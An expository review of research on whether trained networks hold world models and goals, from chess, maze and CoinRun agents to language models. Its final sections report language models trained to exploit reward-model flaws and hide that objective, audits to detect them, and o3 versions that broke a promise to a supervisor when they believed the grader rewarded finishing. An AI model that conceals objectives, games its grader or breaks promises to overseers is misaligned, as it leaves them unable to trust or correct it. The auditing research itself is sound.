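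Sandmann and colleagues then found that look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but 87.3% of them required a sacrifice, and the last layers favour safe moves. When the researchers altered the network's activity so that the opponent's threats counted for less, it solved 71.7% of them. A search of the kind used in training put an average of 93.1% of its effort on the right move, so the training method favoured the right move too.

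### Taxi routes without a coherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to continue lists of directions between places in Manhattan. Each list gave a start and destination, followed by turns such as "north" and "east". The networks never saw a map. Their preferred next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. Probes of the networks' internal states identified the current junction more than 90% of the time.

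Legal turns are a weak test, however. In a game of Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high that players must fill completely, someone who ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole onward journeys. If two routes lead to the same junction and have the same destination, a network with a coherent map should allow the same onward journeys after both. To simulate detours, they also replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones that kept the destination within reach.

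| Routes used in training | Agreement after two routes to the same place (1 is perfect) | Valid journeys, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The researchers also drew the map implied by a network's routes. Even the map from the network trained on random wandering had streets labelled "north-west" that pointed east, and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional slips don't explain this, because the researchers got a much more accurate map when they used routes from the true map and added errors at the same rate.

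Yet this network coped with detours at half of its turns, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a network fragile. The kind of routes it was trained on seems to matter more. It also had more data than the others, but the second network in the table did no better than the first despite being just as large and having ten times as much data. Shortest routes never include a recovery from a wrong turn, whereas random routes cover turns that a sensible driver would avoid. The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello, where a network trained on championship games failed these tests and one trained on artificial games passed them.

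### Orbits without a force law

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted where planets would go next with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. To test what the network had learned that would transfer to a new task, the researchers trained it further on a small number of examples to report the force on each planet, then checked its answers on other examples.

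The answers were poor. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's answers and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. In Othello, similar networks tended to treat different boards as alike if the boards allowed the same next moves, and predicting a legal move doesn't require telling such boards apart.

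One can object that predicting an orbit doesn't require the force. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network could fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue the curve. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a network can do this. They first identified a flaw in the 2025 set-up, which had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols. The network therefore had to learn which bins were neighbours, and had done so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped errors from accumulating.

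The result then depended on how many past positions the network could see. With 100, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the force was almost perfect (0.999) and the ellipse was worse (about 0.9). There is a simple reason for the second result. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

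so a network with two positions can hardly predict the third without working out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network with 100 positions has another option, and the longer record also gave more accurate predictions. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the ellipse.

This qualifies the 2025 findings but doesn't overturn them. Liu and colleagues simulated one planet at a time around a sun of fixed mass, and they probed the network for the force instead of testing whether it could apply the force to a new task. They also had to know what to look for and restrict the network to get that result.

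### Built-in models that predict badly

A network without an explicit model can learn part of one, as the Sokoban player did. The reverse also happens. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, published in October, examined agents whose designers had given them a separate component for learning a predictive model. Such an agent turns a state of the world, s, into an internal code, r(s), and then predicts how each action, a, will change the code. If f is the true effect of an action and f̂ the learned one, the paper calls the model faithful when

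f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

and different states always have different codes. The equation is the strict version of the mapping test with actions added. A doorstop with one unchanging code would satisfy it, which is why the second condition is needed.

In one task, the agent TD-MPC2 had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart. A version that received images and the true velocities scored 865, close to the 878 scored by a version that received the full state. But 30 steps ahead, the first version's predicted codes explained only 5% of the variation in the codes it later formed from the images, compared with 83% for the second version. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the parts of the agent that choose and evaluate actions may hold their own predictive information, which makes up for the poor model. The agent also receives a new observation at every step, so it may have little need for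 accurate predictions 30 steps ahead.

Another agent, LeWM, learns its model without reward and then plans with it, so it has no such alternative. Working from images, it scored 151, even though its predictions ten steps ahead were 97% accurate by the same measure. With the full state, it scored 757. The tests covered only three simple tasks, and the paper presents the results as counterexamples, not as a claim about all agents of this kind.

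### Why the results differ

The networks' successes and failures come partly from differences in their tasks. The chess and Sokoban networks receive the whole board as input, so neither has to work out the present position from past moves. The taxi network has to, and it did so inconsistently. Two routes to the same junction give it different inputs, whereas the chess network receives the same input whichever order of moves led to a position.

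Training also penalised different mistakes. A Sokoban player that explores will push boxes into corners and lose reward for it, so a record of what pushes do is useful. A network trained to copy shortest routes isn't penalised for failing after a wrong turn. But the distinction between reward and imitation doesn't fully explain the difference, since the network that imitated random wandering handled detours well and the chess network learned look-ahead by imitation.

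The detour test was also a much more systematic search for failures than the Sokoban tests. Bush and colleagues tried a few unusual boards, with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared, and the network often adapted its plans. But the chess puzzles with sacrifices show that failures can be concentrated in rare positions, so a few boards could miss them. The taxi result doesn't contradict the theorem about general agents, because a network that often fails after one or two forced turns isn't competent at a wide range of goals.

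The studies also set different standards for what counts as a model. The Sokoban network gets credit for a partial record of what pushes do, while the first orbit network fails because it lacks a law that its task didn't require. An ellipse is a good model for predicting where a planet will be next month, but not for predicting where it would go if the sun lost half its mass.

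## Maze networks: finding out what a trained policy pursues

The Sokoban network pursued the goal its designers intended, so researchers could concentrate on how it achieved that goal. Other networks have kept their skills in new surroundings but used them to pursue a different goal. Such a network's goal can be hard to identify, because the intended goal and the wrong one may produce identical behaviour during training.

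### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin ended the level and earned the only reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one that earned it reward.

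Success rates alone can hide this failure, because the moved coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent was trained to open chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

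More varied training helps. The coin agent improved greatly when 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which coins were spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. But designers can add the right kind of variety only if they have thought of the wrong goal the agent might learn or have a method that finds it.

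### Testing what the coin agent controls

Powers's test for the controlled variable is a way to compare possible goals. The application below is not a published experiment, although Langosco and colleagues tried two of its three disturbances. The agent might be controlling its distance to the coin, its distance to the end wall or its speed to the right. Or it might be controlling none of these and just holding down the "right" button between jumps.

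| Disturbance | Controls distance to coin | Controls distance to wall | Controls speed to the right | Holds down "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin away from the end | Goes to the coin | Runs to the wall | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| Coin away from the end, and a wall the agent can run through | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall or returns to it | Runs through | Runs through |
| Floor that slides slowly to the left | Still reaches the coin | Still reaches the wall | Makes up the lost speed | Loses the speed of the slide |

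Moving the coin, the first disturbance, gave evidence against the trained agent pursuing the coin. The baseline agent missed 44.5% of the moved coins, which is a rough estimate of the miss rate without control. The trained agent missed 40.9%, so the ratio of the two rates was 1.09. If the trained agent had been controlling its distance to the coin and had missed only 2%, the ratio would have been about 22.

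An agent that misses the coin nearly always finishes at the wall, so its final distance from the wall hardly varies, but an ordinary wall would stop the agent whether or not the agent sensed it. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it ran straight through all 114 times it got there, so the wall also fails as a candidate for the agent's goal.

Yet the wall did affect the critic, a second network that estimated future reward during training. The agent learned from these estimates. They were highest for positions next to the wall, and the presence of a coin did not noticeably change them. The agent and the critic therefore learned different goals.

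Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as "move right", which fits both of the remaining columns. The sliding floor would show which one applies. If the agent normally runs at 10 squares a second and the floor slides backwards at 1, an agent that controls its speed will stay close to 10, provided it has speed in reserve, and one that holds down the button will drop to 9. If the agent does make up the lost speed, the last step is to hide the scenery that shows how fast it is moving and check that it stops compensating. Only an agent that passes this test keeps its speed steady against interference, while the one that holds down the button has a habit that normally takes it to the right.

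Even a successful test would cover only one task. *Ensoul* (2023) notes that the method doesn't identify everything a system can control, or what makes it switch from controlling one variable to another.

### Cheese or corner

Switching was important in another of the agents from the 2021 study, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) put the cheese elsewhere and examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them and went towards the corner in many of the others.

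Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the corner, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict this even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps, so a cheese just behind a wall attracted the agent more than its walking distance would suggest. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

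They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activity laid out like the maze, and eleven of them were active around the position of the cheese. To check that the network uses these channels, the researchers edited the activity at that layer. Some edits used a "cheese vector", the difference in activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Others used a "top-right vector", the difference in activity between a maze and a version whose reachable corner was higher up.

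| Edit | Effect at the fork |
|---|---|
| Copy the 11 channels from a maze with cheese in a different place | Changed the most likely move in 40% of mazes |
| Copy them from a maze with cheese in the same place | Changed it in 11% |
| Subtract the cheese vector | Made moves towards the cheese much less likely |
| Add the cheese vector | None |
| Add the top-right vector | Made moves towards the corner more likely |
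| Subtract the top-right vector | Did not make them less likely |

Changing a single number out of 32,768 could also send the agent to a chosen part of the maze, as if the cheese were there, but this control was only partial. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average probability per step of taking the direct route to the target was 0.65 with one edited channel and 0.70 with all eleven. At a constant 0.70 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 3% of the time. Moving real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

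Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the cheese maze in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* and varied how many training levels had the cheese away from the corner. With ordinary training, agents kept going to the corner unless about 10% or more of the levels were of this kind. This is because if only 1% of levels reward going to the cheese rather than the corner, an agent that ignores the cheese loses at most 1% of the possible reward, and training may stop before correcting such a small loss.

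Their alternative trains more often on levels with high regret, where the agent earned much less reward than it could have. A level where the agent ignores the cheese has high regret, so the method can find levels that expose a wrong goal without anyone specifying that goal in advance. In the cheese maze, this worked when only 1% of levels were separating levels. It did less well with keys and chests, where one version was worse than ordinary training. That version estimated the highest possible reward from the agent's own past attempts, which had rarely succeeded on the separating levels. The method also needs a correct reward on those levels and some way of generating them.

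*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) trains a small network to reach a goal by either of two routes, then introduces a preference for one route by adding fixed offsets to the trained network's activity. It computes these offsets from a stated behavioural objective, rather than from the difference between successful runs by each route, as earlier methods do.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

These experiments rely on people to think of possible goals and compare them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for each candidate goal. The proposal follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

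A goal becomes a *utility function*, which gives a number for how good each outcome is. Real agents make mistakes, so the measure doesn't assume that the agent always picks the best action. For each level of success, it uses the most random policy that achieves that level, which adds as few assumptions as possible. This is why they call the measure *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*. For a single decision, these policies have the form

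π(a|s) = exp(β·U(a,s)) / Σ exp(β·U(a′,s))

Here U(a,s) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and the sum covers every available action a′. The number β sets how reliably the policy picks better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high β it always chooses the best. With n actions available, the score is

the maximum over β of the average of [ln π(a|s) − ln(1/n)]

where the average is over what the agent actually does. It measures how much better the goal predicts the agent's actions than a random guess would.

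Take a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off. Let the utility be +1 if the room moves towards 20 °C and −1 if it moves away, and score each decision separately. If the thermostat makes the right choice a fraction q of the time, the best β makes the formula predict the right choice with probability q. The score is then ln 2 + q·ln q + (1 − q)·ln(1 − q):

| Device | Right choices | Score per decision |
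|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 100% | 0.69 |
| Thermostat with an unreliable sensor | 80% | 0.19 |
| Random switching | 50% | 0 |
| Thermostat wired backwards | 0% | 0.69 |
| Heater stuck on, room too cold half the time | 50% | 0 |
| Heater stuck on, room too cold 90% of the time | 90% | 0.37 |

A working thermostat gets the highest possible score for a choice between two actions, and a random policy gets zero. The backwards thermostat also gets the maximum, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a device a negative score instead. The stuck heater doesn't sense the temperature, yet in a cold enough climate it scores higher than the thermostat with the unreliable sensor.

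Scores for separate decisions add up, so a thermostat that makes one decision a minute could reach 998 in a day, while a mouse that makes a single perfect choice between left and right scores 0.69. The total therefore measures the amount of evidence for a goal and is a poor measure of how sophisticated the agent is.

The measure is more useful for comparing goals in a single agent. A rough calculation can treat each maze in the cheese study as one choice between the cheese and the corner. The goal "get the cheese" predicts 71.4% of the choices, for a score of 0.09. A goal that depends on the three distances predicts 82.4%, for a score of 0.23. This supports the view that the agent's goal depends on the situation, although the calculation counts every failure to reach the cheese as a choice of the corner, and the agent sometimes went to neither.

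### What the scores can't settle

In the coin agent's training levels, "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" all predict nearly the same actions, so they would score nearly the same. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure applies only to situations where the agent has been observed. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that the problem remains even if we assume a world model guides the agent. They derive theoretical limits on how well the agent's past behaviour predicts what it will do in new environments.

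Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse that runs to cheese might be after cheese in general, that particular piece or anything yellow. In their view, a score measures how well an observer's formal description fits the mouse, not a property of the mouse. Experiments can partly answer this objection, as the test with the yellow gem did by separating colour from shape. But an experiment can distinguish only between goals that someone has thought to compare, and one can always divide a goal more finely.

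Some of their other examples are less damaging. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese, a stone that can't move and a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. The score in each case is zero because no action affects the outcome. That seems right if zero means no evidence of a goal, as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it.

The choice of variables causes more trouble. Any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking the actions it takes. The observer can avoid this only by defining goals over outcomes and leaving out actions. But if the observer also leaves out the outcome the agent pursues, the score can be misleadingly low.

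A low score can also result from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues compared how likely an agent's path would be if it were heading for some square of a grid with how likely it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. They put the probability of being goal-directed above 0.99 for an agent that reliably walked to where its target used to be, and at 0.07 for one that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. Someone who saw only the second agent's failures could not tell what it had learned to reach. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires the agent to earn low reward, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026) points out that they never define "low".

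One answer is to measure ability separately, as *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) does by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks will build a poor tower, but it can still get full marks for goal-directedness if it does its best.

Another approach is to find out what the agent believes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through text grids towards a goal square, and used probes to decode a rough map from its internal activity. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map, so many mistakes may have come from a poor map rather than the lack of a goal. But some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate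 map by chance, since there are only four directions, and overall the agent's moves matched the decoded map slightly less well than the real grid. Simple edits to the activity also didn't reliably change the agent's behaviour, so the evidence that it uses this map is weaker than the evidence for the cheese channels.

The same agent also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves in those grids were towards the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so its success rate alone would not have shown the key's influence.

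### Goals without search

Researchers also disagree about which systems to worry about. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained network that does this is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective it searches with is its *mesa-objective*. Its *behavioural objective* is the one an observer would infer from its actions. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. It still has a behavioural objective, but only the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap.

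Hubinger and colleagues focus on search because it can find new ways of reaching a goal. They compare training to evolution, which produced humans who built computers, something evolution had never selected for. They assume that search is enough to make a system's goals coherent, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* adds that some tasks don't need search, since a few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly.

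Abram Demski objects to this definition in "Selection vs Control". He divides optimisation into *selection*, which compares options directly, and *control*, which includes thermostats. He doesn't want to limit the word "optimisation" to either. A controller need not represent its utility function, so an observer may have to infer it, and there may be no single correct answer. In "Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control" (2020), he asks what follows if training produces a controller that pursues a goal without search.

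The coin agent may be such a controller. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and an agent that keeps moving right and jumps over obstacles has no need to search. A test for search alone would not flag it. A test for a world model might show that the network registers monsters and lava, but this wouldn't reveal where the agent was heading, so an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal could pass both tests.

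A fixed goal may be especially hard to find. The cheese moved from maze to maze, so the network's activity had to change with it, and researchers could look for that change. But "right" is the same direction in every level, so a preference for it could be built into the weights without a varying signal, just as the metal strip in a simple thermostat can be set to switch at one temperature without storing a number. This might also be why subtracting the top-right vector didn't weaken the maze agent's attraction to the corner, though nobody has shown that. Goals are also hard to read from weights. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given their weights did no better than chance at telling which task each had learned. They think this is because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

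A system can also search by trying options in the world instead of evaluating them internally. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* compares choosing a rock from a pile by weighing the rocks on a balance scale with choosing one from a spreadsheet of their masses. Weighing them needs no record that could be wrong. A bacterium that tries one direction after another is searching in this sense, but looking inside it wouldn't reveal a list of possible routes.

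Detecting search is still worthwhile because a system that searches can find ways round new obstacles, but it doesn't reveal what the search is for. Powers's test, unlike Hubinger and colleagues' criterion, doesn't require search. A thermostat passes, as would a trained controller that senses a quantity and acts to keep it steady. A bottle cap fails because it holds back the water without sensing it.

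Inspection can also reveal a wrong goal in a policy that neither searches nor predicts, if the policy is simple enough to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies that are decision trees, which choose each action through a short series of yes-or-no tests. One such policy consistently crossed a grid containing lava to reach the goal. Reading the tree showed that the policy had not learned the intended task, and it did get stuck when the goal or the lava moved. After further training on varied grids, the policy solved them and was still readable. The maze network has 3.5 million weights, too many for anyone to read in this way.

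## Language models with hidden objectives

Unlike the maze network, a language model can use words to reveal or conceal its goal. Developers usually train it partly with rewards from a *grader*, which may be a set of automatic tests or a reward model, a second network that estimates how much people would like an answer. Graders have flaws, and a model can earn reward by exploiting them. Researchers have built models with the hidden objective of exploiting such flaws to see whether auditors could discover it.

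### A model trained to please a flawed grader

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave four teams a language model to investigate. The teams knew neither its objective nor how Anthropic had trained it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on a public model in three stages:

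1. The model read invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for film recommendations, needless decimal places and country populations in brackets.
2. Further training favoured answers that exploited most of these biases. Marks and colleagues used examples and reinforcement learning, while the replication used pairs of better and worse answers.
3. More training taught the model not to reveal its objective. This fitted one of the biases in the documents, according to which reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training.

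The replication left five biases out of the second stage. The model had been trained on text about these biases but never rewarded for exploiting them, yet the second stage made it exploit them more often too. This is good evidence that it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the model's hidden objective. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into thousands of features that each respond to a particular kind of content. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies.

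Marks and colleagues found that prompting the model to write the user's next message instead of its own revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Asking the model to continue a third-person description of a strangely behaved assistant did so in 11.4%. In the replication, both methods almost always failed after the third stage.

The replication also found a feature that was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or urging someone to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. But in the original public model the feature responded mostly to technical and scientific text, so an auditor who came across it might not have guessed the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a game with human teams and are unsure whether the feature would have helped them.

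### Audits by AI agents

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played it many times. Working alone under realistic conditions, the agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. To counter this, the developers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and inspecting the model's internal activity were key to its success. However, the developers had used the same game to improve the agent, so it may succeed less often with an unfamiliar model.

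*AuditBench* covers more cases, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses each time and succeeded if any of them was correct.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
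| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many automatic prompts that make the model write as the user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the model's activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The last tool hindered the investigation because the altered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Tools that read internal activity helped with some behaviours. In one group of models that were biased against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts using conversation alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with a tool that describes internal activity in words.

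How the researchers had trained a model affected success as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. In all these audits, researchers had planted the behaviours, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training.

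*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a narrower test, in which researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including promoting an invented brand of mousse. They removed the part of each model's activity that could be explained by features shared with other models. In the remainder, the feature matching the planted objective ranked first in all six sets of runs. But the ranking compared prompts that brought out the objective with prompts that didn't, so an auditor facing an unknown objective would first have to find prompts that brought it out.

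### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Ordinary training might also produce an objective that nobody planted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for one such objective, *reward-seeking*: a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, as with the coin and the wall, a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves like one pursuing its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

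Telling the model in a prompt that the grader's preferences conflict with users' preferences doesn't work reliably, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on that information.

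Changing one belief was not enough, since a model that learns what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. In one, the grader preferred Python's compact way of building lists and users preferred explicit loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of compact lists when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

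A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account, covering four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gap changed little when two of those three conflicted with each other, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two.

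Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. In the documents, either the grader or OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, and the other wanted honesty.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
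| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it read any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents didn't teach it to cheat. Its behaviour after reading them showed that it could keep its promise, and that it usually did when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap correctly indicated which party each version was trained to please. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The gap was also larger for two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On the Python tasks, the average gap rose from 33 to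 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also warn that the method might find no gap in a new model because the documents failed to change the model's beliefs.

### Is this Powers's test?

The method resembles Powers's test for the controlled variable. The suspected variable is the grader's approval, as the model represents it. Changing what the grader rewards disturbs that variable, because an answer that would have earned approval no longer does.

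A model without control, one that ignored both beliefs, would break its promise equally often in the two conditions. Whatever that rate was, it would satisfy the grader 50% of the time on average, because breaking the promise satisfies the grader in one condition and keeping it does so in the other. The late version satisfied the grader in 87% of runs in one condition and 91% in the other, an average of 89%, compared with 58% for the early version. Setting the grader against the leadership also distinguishes between two possible goals, just as widening the sideways gap in the cursor task distinguished vertical distance from slope.

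Højmark and colleagues describe their measure as the causal sensitivity of behaviour to beliefs and don't draw this comparison, which holds only in part. In the cursor task, people see each error and correct it. The grader in the documents was fictional, so the model never received a verdict it could use to correct an answer. It could have worked out the right answer from its belief alone, as a fielder might predict where a ball will land. The experiment shows that beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, but not that a feedback loop produces the effect.

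It also can't show why the model sides with the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect another aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also argues that motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself.

### How fully a model pursues the goal it has

Other tests start from a known goal and ask how much of its ability a model applies to it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* uses the score

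goal-directedness = (R − R₀)/(R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random and R* is the result it would get by using its abilities fully. The researchers estimated R* by testing each ability separately.

Their tasks used blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall:

- In the first task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block had a typical error of 10%, but the model could repeat measurements as often as it liked.
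- In the second, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- In the third, it also had to build the two towers while random actions sometimes replaced its own and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia appeared.
- The fourth task combined all these difficulties.

With five blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the tallest pair makes one of 17.5. Suppose a model can measure blocks accurately enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but the towers it builds average 16. Its score is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

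Most of the eight models tested in early 2025 fell short of a full score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Models often took too few measurements. They measured a block more often when they only had to report its height than when measuring was the first step in building a tower. Prompts that urged them to try hard helped only somewhat. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

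In the grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues, the agent did worse as the task became harder, but it coped well with intermediate goals and with changes that didn't affect the difficulty. It was also sometimes drawn to a useless key, which shows a limit of such tests. A model pursuing a goal the examiner hasn't thought of can appear not to be using its full ability.

### A stored description or a standing correction

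None of these experiments shows how a network stores an objective. One hypothesis is that it holds a readable description, such as "get a high score from the reward model", and uses it when planning. Another is that the network contains no description of the objective, and training has instead given it a lasting tendency to correct one kind of discrepancy, such as an answer that lacks something the grader rewards. The first is close to learned search with an explicit objective, and the second is a form of learned control.

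Experiments show that auditors can find some planted objectives, and that one model's behaviour depended more on its beliefs about a grader as training went on. The suggestion that a hidden objective could be a bare tendency rests instead on analogy with thermostats and other feedback systems, and none of these audits tested it. The theorem about general agents doesn't settle the question either, because it recovers what an agent can predict, not its goals.

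The two hypotheses do predict different results:

| Method | Stored description | Standing correction |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Find the same objective across many tasks, even when there is nothing to correct | Find the discrepancy and the response to it, but no separate objective |
| Tools that turn activity into text | Name the objective | Name what the model has noticed and what it is about to do |
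| Behavioural tests | New information about how to reach the objective changes behaviour at once, and the model can delay acting for a later advantage | The model corrects familiar discrepancies despite interference, but misses unfamiliar ones and doesn't delay |

The behavioural evidence favours some kind of stored description. The model in the replication exploited biases it had only read about, and the o3 versions changed their coding style after reading documents that contained no examples of a model doing so. In one run, o3 recalled in its written reasoning that the grader rewarded single quotation marks, then used them throughout its code. A fixed tendency to use one style couldn't explain this.

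The network might store readable facts about what the grader wants and also have a more general tendency to make its answers fit them, without storing a description of that tendency. Similarly, a thermostat has a reading of the temperature but no statement that it should keep the room warm. This combination fits the o3 results as well as a fully described objective does.

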